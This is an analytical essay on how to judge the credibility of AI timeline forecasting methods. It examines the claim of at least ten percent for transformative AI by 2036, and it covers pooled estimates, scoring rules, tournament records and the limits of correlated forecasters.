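# Criteria for counting an AI timeline forecasting method as credible

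## The ten percent claim and why it depends on which methods count

AI timeline forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to transform the world. Some forecasters survey AI researchers. Others extrapolate the cost of computing, reason from how long earlier technologies took to arrive, or combine the guesses of people who have done well on shorter-range questions. Their estimates differ by decades, and because the event has never happened, nobody can check the methods against a past result.

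The ten percent floor is the claim, repeated since 2016, that transformative AI has at least a ten percent chance of arriving by 2036 and that no well-supported method gives a lower probability. At least one careful and well-known method does give a lower probability, so either something disqualifies that method or the claim means something weaker than it first appears to.

### What the forecasts are about

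Holden Karnofsky wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed one, which a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology that then drives such a transition. It could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages in 2016. Or it could be a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

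Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stricter target than transformative AI. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined it as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. An AI that sped up science enormously but could not run a company well could be transformative without being AGI. So the probability of transformative AI by any given date should be at least about as high as that of AGI, and usually somewhat higher.

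A forecasting method is a repeatable way of reaching a probability or a date, such as a model, a survey, a tournament or a market price. The method is distinct from its output, which will change when the inputs do. A pooled probability combines the outputs of several methods into a single figure.

### What Karnofsky claimed in 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". The percentages are the chance of the event, and the robustness levels describe how well each percentage would survive further work. Karnofsky was fairly, though not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would produce a figure of ten percent or more, and highly confident that it would produce one percent or more. He therefore allowed that a much better informed person might arrive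 at six percent, but he almost ruled out half a percent.

He went further, writing that a figure below ten percent "would have no solid justification I can identify at this time". This claim covered only what he had found so far. He did not expect to come across such a justification within six months, but he thought one might turn up within a year with enough effort.

In the same passage, Karnofsky conceded that no solid basis exists for estimating the probability at all, which makes it somewhat awkward to demand justification only for estimates under ten percent. He answered that the investigation could have come out differently. He would have given a much lower estimate if his technical advisers had found a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems in AI, or if they had offered lower odds themselves. Expert surveys with much later dates would also have changed his thinking, as would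 evidence that computers were still several decades short of the brain's processing power. He also didn't assign ten percent to every uncertain prospect. He gave a probability of five percent or less that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years.

That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the claim depend more on its inputs. Karnofsky thought the most useful survey was Müller and Bostrom's, published in 2014, which asked researchers by what year they saw a ten percent chance of machines that can carry out most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected the respondents were answering off the cuff, and he did not believe surveys and trends alone would justify his view. The rest of his case came from discussions with a few researchers he knew well, and he could not share most of what they had told him. Readers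 who accept only evidence they can inspect are therefore left with the surveys and trends, which Karnofsky himself thought insufficient.

### A figure below the line

Five years later, in *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky estimated a chance of "more than" ten percent by 2036 and summarized his evidence in a one-page table. Three of its rows give a probability for 2036.

| Method | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 | Where Karnofsky placed it |
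|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% | Probability estimates |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% | Probability estimates |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% | Burden of proof |

Biological anchors is a model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things humans do, and when someone could afford it. Semi-informative priors, the method in Davidson's report, uses only how long and how hard people have tried to build AGI without success.

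The evidence Karnofsky offered for a figure above ten percent includes an estimate of eight percent. He treated this estimate as a starting point, a probability someone might hold before looking at any details of AI progress. In a companion essay, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he described Davidson's results as lower than his own "but not much lower", and concluded that evidence about AI itself did not have to overcome an enormous burden of proof.

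The eight percent is also only a central estimate. In Open Philanthropy's report, Davidson considered results from 1 to 18 percent plausible. For the survey row, Karnofsky mentioned in a note to the table that a minority of respondents had answered a slightly different wording of the question and had given much later dates. Someone who preferred that wording might find, within the row marked 20, a second method that gives a probability under ten percent for 2036.

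### Three readings of the floor

"At least ten percent by 2036" can mean that every credible method gives at least ten percent, that the pooled probability is at least ten percent, or that no reasonable person may give a lower probability. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the eight percent figure has different implications for each.

If semi-informative priors counts as a credible method, its eight percent estimate contradicts the claim that every credible method gives at least ten percent. The claim can be defended in two ways. The first is that Davidson was forecasting AGI, so his eight percent is compatible with ten percent or more for transformative AI, which is an easier target. This has some force, since the gap is only two percentage points. But it doesn't help with the low end of his range, which is one percent, and Karnofsky himself did not regard the mismatch of definitions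 as a major issue. The second defence is that the eight percent is a prior, a probability that its holder expects to revise as further evidence comes in. Davidson agreed, and in the report for Open Philanthropy he listed what might revise it. Expert surveys and Cotra's model would raise it, the distance between AI systems of the time and AGI would lower it for the next few years, and economic history could move it either way. But excluding a prior because it is not a forecast requires a rule about which methods count, and a person who adopts that rule is no longer reporting that all the methods agree.

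The claim about the pooled probability does much better. The simplest pool is a weighted average. If method *i* gives probability *pᵢ* and has weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to one, the pooled probability is

*P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*

In 2022 *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, an outside check of the table written for a competition in criticising influential arguments, used the underlying studies to put the three probabilities for 2036 at 25, 18 and 8 percent. Their simple average is 17 percent. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. This method gives about 16 percent. A weighted average would fall below ten percent only if roughly 85 percent of the weight went to semi-informative priors, the source of the 8 percent figure,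 and the rest were split between the other two.

The margin is less secure than that suggests. The red team also fitted whole probability curves to the three sets of figures and combined them in four ways. Three of the results for 2036 were 18 or 19 percent, and the fourth was 8 percent. The team meant this only as a rough check, but it shows that the choice of curve, which few readers would think to ask about, can move the pooled estimate across the ten percent line.

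A similar thing happens in a larger pool. In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed five models and recorded the year in which each reaches a cumulative probability of ten percent. The year was 2031 for biological anchors and 2042, 2044, 2047 and 2060 for the other four. The weighted average of the five still reached ten percent in 2032, because Epoch's staff had given biological anchors half of the total weight, and a model with half the weight needs to reach only 20 percent to bring the average up to ten by itself. Individual staff members gave it weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.83. At 0.14, and with the red team's reading of 18 percent, biological anchors would contribute less than three points by 2036. Epoch warned that its averages were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the way of combining them. A pool can therefore reach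 ten percent by 2036 even when most of its methods do not, and whether it does depends partly on who chose the weights.

Davidson's eight percent does not directly refute the claim that no reasonable person may go below ten percent, because someone can accept his method as a good one and still think it unreasonable to ignore everything else. Cotra's view is stronger evidence against it. Her own best guess for 2036 was 18 percent, but *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* reproduces her remark that anything from about 2 to about 45 percent "could potentially be defensible". If the person who built the main model that gives more than ten percent would tolerate an estimate of two percent, then ten percent is not the lowest reasonable estimate. Karnofsky never claimed that it was, and the closest he came was his highly robust lower bound of one percent.

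These figures are also becoming dated. Karnofsky's twenty years began in May 2016, and later writers settled on the end of 2036 as the date. From the end of December 2026, "by 2036" will mean within ten years. Davidson's eight percent covered the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 and assumed that nobody had built AGI before 2021, so it needs updating once six of those years have passed. Some forecasters who stress how little anyone knows also have forecasts that imply well above ten percent. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that there is not enough evidence to pin the date down. But in an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, he gave a median of 2038, meaning he thinks transformative AI is as likely as not to arrive by then. On any distribution of an ordinary shape, that implies far more than ten percent by the end of 2036.

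### Four tests for a method

On any of these readings, somebody has to decide which methods to consider. An admission rule determines whether a method counts at all. Excluding a method is more drastic than giving it a low weight, because exclusion removes even its small effect on the pooled figure and prevents it from serving as a counterexample to "every credible method". Four candidate rules appear in this literature, though the people who use them do not always state them as rules.

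Past accuracy is the most familiar criterion. In 2016, Karnofsky already had colleagues reviewing research on forecasting, especially the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, and trying to find out how accurate old long-range predictions about technology had been. Among forecasts based on personal judgment, Epoch AI's staff gave the most weight to those from Samotsvety, a team whose members have strong records in forecasting contests.

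Another test is whether a method is independent of communities that already expect short timelines. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that people who answer surveys about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it. By 2021 he agreed with sceptics that the discussion was too "small, homogeneous and insular", but he rejected the conclusion that everyone should wait for a mature field of experts before acting. The red team counted six Open Philanthropy analyses among the nine pieces behind his table. A commenter on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, a forum post of Epoch's survey of models, wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were of one another.

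The remaining two tests are similar but distinct. A method has explicit and checkable assumptions if an outsider can change an input and see how the output changes. Davidson built his report for Open Philanthropy with this in mind and urged readers to enter their own values in an online tool. Transparent reasoning covers every step from the evidence to the final number, including the judgment that no model captures. Karnofsky's 2021 table shows that a forecast can draw on explicit models without making its reasoning transparent. Two of its three rows with figures for 2036 are explicit models, but a reader cannot work out how he got from those rows to "more than 10%". *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* asked him to state how much weight he had given each source.

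Some of these criteria test a method, and others test a forecaster. Epoch AI therefore asked its staff separate questions about each. For a model, it asked how likely the assumptions and methodology were to be essentially accurate. For a person or group, it asked how likely they were to be well calibrated on this problem, meaning that things they give a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. Epoch's review includes both Cotra's model, which has a median of 2052, and her personal forecast, which she updated after publishing the model and which has a median of 2040. A good record of past predictions would be a reason to trust her personal forecast, but it would be little evidence for the model's median, which depends on whether the computation in a brain is a good guide to the computation that AI needs.

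## Past track record

Weather forecasters' past accuracy is easy to check because they make a prediction every day and learn the answer the next. Anyone who applies the same test to AI timelines has to use a track record on other questions.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters measure accuracy with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number, because a single outcome can't prove a 10 percent forecast right or wrong. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A 10 percent forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

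The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is 10 percent and reports some probability *p*. The expected score is

*0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²*

If a forecaster believes an event has a 10 percent chance, reporting 10 percent gives an expected Brier score of 0.090, where lower is better. Reporting 2 percent, perhaps to look sober, gives 0.096, and reporting 30 percent to sound an alarm gives 0.130. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does.

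Calibration can be judged only over many questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which participants could add a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. On one benchmark of machine-learning problems, 87 percent of the ranges contained it, but on the revenue of three AI companies only 58 percent did. The average over seven questions was 77 percent, which is close to the target, but seven questions are too few to establish good calibration. When revenue surges, nearly everyone's range misses together, so a hundred ranges on one question give far less evidence of calibration than a hundred separate questions.

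### Why short-range questions stand in

Transformative AI will arrive once or not at all, so a timeline method gets one result, and even that result would reveal little. If one method gives an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and another gives 10 percent, its arrival by then would favour the second method by 1.25 to 1, and its absence would favour the first by about 1.02 to 1. Getting ten-to-one evidence that 10 percent was the better figure would take roughly 900 independent questions of the same kind. A track record can expose a method that is badly wrong, but nobody will ever compile one good enough to show whether a method's estimate should be above or below 10 percent.

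Years that pass without AGI are some evidence for methods that gave it a lower probability. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, Davidson's forecast of 8 percent over sixteen years implies a 97 percent probability that the first six pass without AGI, while a forecast of 25 percent over the same period implies 90 percent. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, those six years will favour Davidson's forecast by about 1.08 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

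The remaining option is to use questions that resolve within months or a few years, and to assume that whoever does well on those will also do well on long-range questions. For people, this assumption is at least partly testable. Biological anchors and semi-informative priors don't predict next year's benchmark scores, so a short-range record can't show whether either method is credible.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

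The largest test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for four months to forecast threats to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. The other 89 were experts in AI, biological and nuclear risk, and related fields.

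XPT participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. For distant questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Hadshar pointed out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that these were the first AI timeline forecasts superforecasters had made with an incentive to be accurate.

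By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three were scores that language models reached on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

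| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance, but educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

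Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

If past accuracy decides which methods count, trend extrapolation should rank above any individual forecaster. Older work also supports this ranking. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts as part of Karnofsky's investigation at Open Philanthropy, cited a study of past technology predictions in which quantitative trend analysis usually beat expert judgment. Yet he gave extrapolations of computing power very little weight as a guide to AI, because estimates of how much computation the brain does differ by many orders of magnitude and most of the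 AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck.

Extrapolation gives a date for transformative AI only after someone has chosen which trend to extend and what level on it counts as transformative, and nobody has a track record at making that choice. The tournament also favored simple rules, because many of its questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change will miss the arrival of transformative AI, even though it will be right every year before then.

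The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on 38 short-range questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the results don't show that better forecasters worried more or less. The estimates concern risk rather than the date of AGI, but the finding undercuts the assumption that accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

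### What the two groups said about AGI

The tournament also asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. Hadshar reports the medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The 2036 figures below are interpolations that assume a constant chance per year between 2030 and 2050.

| Group | Respondents | By 2030 | By 2036 (interpolated) | By 2050 | By 2100 |
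|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | about 7% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | about 18% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | about 22% | 46% | 87% |

Superforecasting in 2022 was thus a second method, alongside Davidson's, that gave a low probability. The superforecasters were also cautious about an easier target, which was a single system passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) and meeting three other criteria. Their median date for this was 2060, and they gave it a 5 percent chance of happening by 2035. Only five AI experts gave figures, so each of their medians is the middle person's answer.

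Both groups' answers also depended heavily on the wording. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 13 percent to AGI by 2070, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. That is lower than the 20.5 percent the tournament had produced for 2050. When the question defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15 percent, they gave 3.8 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100, although the probability by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2070. The AI experts were more inconsistent, giving 15 percent by 2070 and 5 percent by 2100.

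Finding this kind of mistake doesn't take decades. The mistake suggests that neither group had settled views about AGI, and that the superforecasters' 7 percent for 2036 could easily have been several points lower with a different question.

### How far the AI questions favour the experts

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Here the hypotheses are that the experts' probabilities about AI are the better guide, and that the superforecasters' are. For each question, the ratio is the probability the experts gave to what happened, divided by the probability the superforecasters gave. Those are the figures in the last column of the first table. To update, a reader multiplies prior odds by the ratio:

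*odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio*

If the four questions were independent, their ratios would multiply to 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65. A reader who started undecided would end up more than 98 percent confident in the experts.

The four questions weren't independent. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all measured language models, and companies raised all three scores by training larger models on more data with better methods. A forecaster who underrated that trend in 2022 would have been wrong on all three for the same reason. If all four questions count as a single observation, the natural way to combine their ratios is the geometric mean, about 2.8 to 1. A reader who started out undecided would then be 74 percent confident in the experts.

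The right figure is between these extremes because the questions only partly overlapped. Olympiad problems require long proofs, so someone could have foreseen the gains in the other scores and still doubted that a gold medal would come by 2025. Counting the three language benchmarks as one observation and the olympiad as another gives about 10 to 1. If a single trend drove all the results, the figure should be lower.

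The starting odds also matter. A reader who initially favoured superforecasters four to one, because of their results in earlier tournaments, would switch to favouring the experts 16 to 1 if the four questions were independent. If all four counted as one observation, the same reader would still lean slightly towards the superforecasters.

For judging general forecasting skill, the other 34 questions bring the ratio closer to even, since overall accuracy was nearly equal. They also suggest that the experts' success on AI may reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress rather than better judgement. By 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million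 and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

The experts' advantage on AI might therefore reflect general optimism about technology more than special insight. But the climate experts and the AI experts were different people, and a failure of optimism in one field does not discredit optimism that fits the evidence in another. An earlier contest gives a stronger reason to doubt the experts' advantage. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict progress on MATH and MMLU. They underestimated it, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. But according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts underestimated it by even more. Which group forecasts better seems to depend partly on which experts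 take part.

Even a decisive record of forecasting benchmark scores would not settle whether a method can forecast AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the short-timeline scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how much benchmark scores reveal, so they could agree about next year's scores and still differ by decades on AGI.

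### Forecasts overtaken in 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the questions concern 2030 or 2040, so the panel's record so far rests on the few forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader replied that the set contained only 15 problems,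 and that earlier models had together already solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. If so, the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest, though GPT-5.2 still reached the result expected by the end of 2030 about five years early.

A survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 asked experts and superforecasters to predict AI systems' time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, so most of the increase predicted by the end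 of the year had already happened.

These are only two questions, and the second forecast may yet prove close, since a median is supposed to be too low half the time. Still, the errors run in the same direction as those in the earlier tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by about twice as much as the experts did, on a ten-point scale of technological importance, though they had started lower. They now expect AI to reliably complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

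The same survey asked about AGI, which it defined strictly: a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. (Asking what other panelists will say invites misreading, and readers disputed the description of another such question in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.)

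Multiplying 80 percent by 25 percent implies that the experts put the chance at roughly 20 percent by 2039. Most smooth curves through their figures give 13 to 16 percent by the end of 2036. The same arithmetic implies about 40 percent by 2047 for superforecasters, whereas superforecasters in 2022 gave 20.5 percent by 2050. The people and the question were different, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how far opinion has shifted. But anyone who cites superforecasters as a source of low probabilities should give the year of the forecast.

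### The record of those who expect short timelines

A fair test must also apply to forecasters who expect advanced AI soon. Epoch AI reports on 421 people who, at the start of 2025, forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90 percent expected them by 2040. Their median forecasts for 2025 were good on benchmarks but poor on revenue.

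| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

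Some participants answered after OpenAI announced o3, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24 percent and the SWE-bench score to about 72 percent, so those two forecasts were easier than they look from the starting figures. Even so, a group with unusually short timelines underestimated progress on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, and clearly overestimated it only on SWE-bench.

Epoch also compared the participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmarks, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.39). As in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy did not clearly differ between people with shorter and longer timelines. But few participants had very long timelines, so the survey can't show how a committed sceptic would have done.

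The most detailed short-timeline forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared its predictions for measurable quantities in 2025 with the actual results and concluded that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed.

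The individual grades vary a lot. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the group put the best model's actual score at only 74.5 percent. Time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's published graph, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 1.04 times the pace the group's model actually implied.

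One of the lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that this grade was low mainly because the group had changed its mind about the level of speed-up at the start of 2025.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions may be lenient, and the group's verdict that most of its qualitative predictions were "on pace" is hard to check. However, the group chose a scoring method that lowered its headline figure. A simple average over all 15 predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of them were about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was more favorable on at least one point. It treated the SWE-bench prediction as nearly correct because it credited the same model with 80 percent in August and a later one with 82 percent in September.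 A benchmark score can vary with how much computation the tester allows, and nobody had specified in advance which score would count.

The scenario covered about 2.7 years, from publication to the end of 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, the same events would take a little over four years and end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put the change from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario's ending would slip past 2036 only if the pace fell below a quarter of what the group predicted. So the grading only slightly weakens a forecast of ten percent or more by 2036, provided that the scenario has the right steps in the right order. Comparing the scenario with events in 2025 can't establish that, because the most important steps come later.

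The group's timelines grew longer during 2025. By August 2026 they had become slightly shorter again, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Supporters of short timelines often cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what the years to 2026 would look like. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. The forecast was impressive, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers now remember this essay because it did well. Picking a forecaster after seeing the results overstates skill, just as picking last year's best-performing fund does. The predictions in *AI 2027* are better evidence because readers knew who made them before the results came in.

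Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast AGI by 2027. A scorecard with the same main title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), graded eight of the essay's major predictions. Three were on track, and four were still open or too early to grade. The prediction that openly available models would fade in importance was clearly wrong.

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who registers, offers a longer series. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions about AI. About 70 percent of the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range. The average logarithmic score was 0.70, where an even spread scores zero. The average for all questions of this type on the site was 2.17. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power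 and in the number of research papers. Accuracy was no worse on questions that resolved further ahead, but the paper compared only horizons of less than one year with horizons of about two, which is little help in judging forecasts for 2036.

At the end of October 2022, according to Hadshar, Metaculus forecasters gave median dates of 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The first date had barely changed in almost four years, while the second had moved about eight years earlier. Compared with the 2026 forecast, the 2022 forecast for the stronger system was much too late, but agreement with a later forecast doesn't establish accuracy. If today's forecasters expect AGI too soon, the people who first predicted similar dates will look the most accurate until those dates pass.

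### Older predictions of AI

A common argument against short timelines is that people have predicted AI before and been wrong. The forecasts covered here were made between the 1950s and 2016 by people who knew nothing of present AI systems.

Muehlhauser read histories of the field and tracked down many of the original predictions. He found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, although later writers often exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because earlier optimistic predictions had failed. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software. Optimism was limited even in the first period. In the earliest survey of experts, which Donald Michie published in 1973, almost all respondents expected human-level computing to take more than twenty years, and they divided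 roughly between 20 years, 50 years and longer.

The record therefore contains fewer failed short-timeline predictions by experts than the popular story implies. Muehlhauser worried instead that people who have no idea when a technology will come may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unjustified and anything later seems overconfident. He judged by eye, from a chart of past forecasts, that the median date had moved later by about one year for every year that passed. Forecasts that always put AI the same number of years away reflect little evidence about AI.

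In 2016, Muehlhauser confidently predicted that machines able to do 95 percent of human occupations, including physical ones, at least as well as a typical worker would not exist within ten years. The ten years have now passed without such machines. That counts only a little in his favour, since many people with much shorter timelines would also have given this result a high probability. Even the median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey thought it 90 percent likely that 2024 would pass without such machines.

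The best-known statistical study is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They took the 95 predictions that gave a timeline from a database of 257 predictions about AI, and assigned each a single median date. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. If that were true, it would be a good reason to ignore expert forecasts of AI.

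Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* identified the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had thought the column marked experts, but it recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison.

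The cleaned version of AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 predictions, down from 95. Their median predicted date is still 2030, so about half of the predictions in this supposedly failed record are for dates that have not yet arrived.

Armstrong then redid the analysis by profession. He found that 54 percent of people working specifically on AGI had predicted that AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47 percent of futurists, 27 percent of other AI researchers, and 13 percent of everyone else. The groups were small, but this pattern reverses the original finding, since how soon people expected AI varied considerably with their profession.

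## Independence from communities that expect short timelines

People who work on AGI expect it sooner than people in other fields do. They may know more about it, or the field may attract people who already thought AGI was near. Either way, many of them know one another and have read the same essays, so ten of them agreeing is weaker evidence than ten strangers reaching the same answer separately.

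### How much agreement is worth

Suppose *n* people forecast the same quantity. Their errors average out to zero over many questions and have the same variance *σ²*, which measures how large the errors tend to be. Let *r* be the average correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always makes the same error. The error in the group's average forecast then has the variance

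*(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)*

For *m* independent forecasters the variance would be *σ² / m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as the group's:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Five forecasts with *r* = 0.6 therefore count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5.

| Forecasters | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.47 | 1.19 |
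| 20 | 4.17 | 1.61 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.66 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling | 5.00 | 1.67 | 1.25 |

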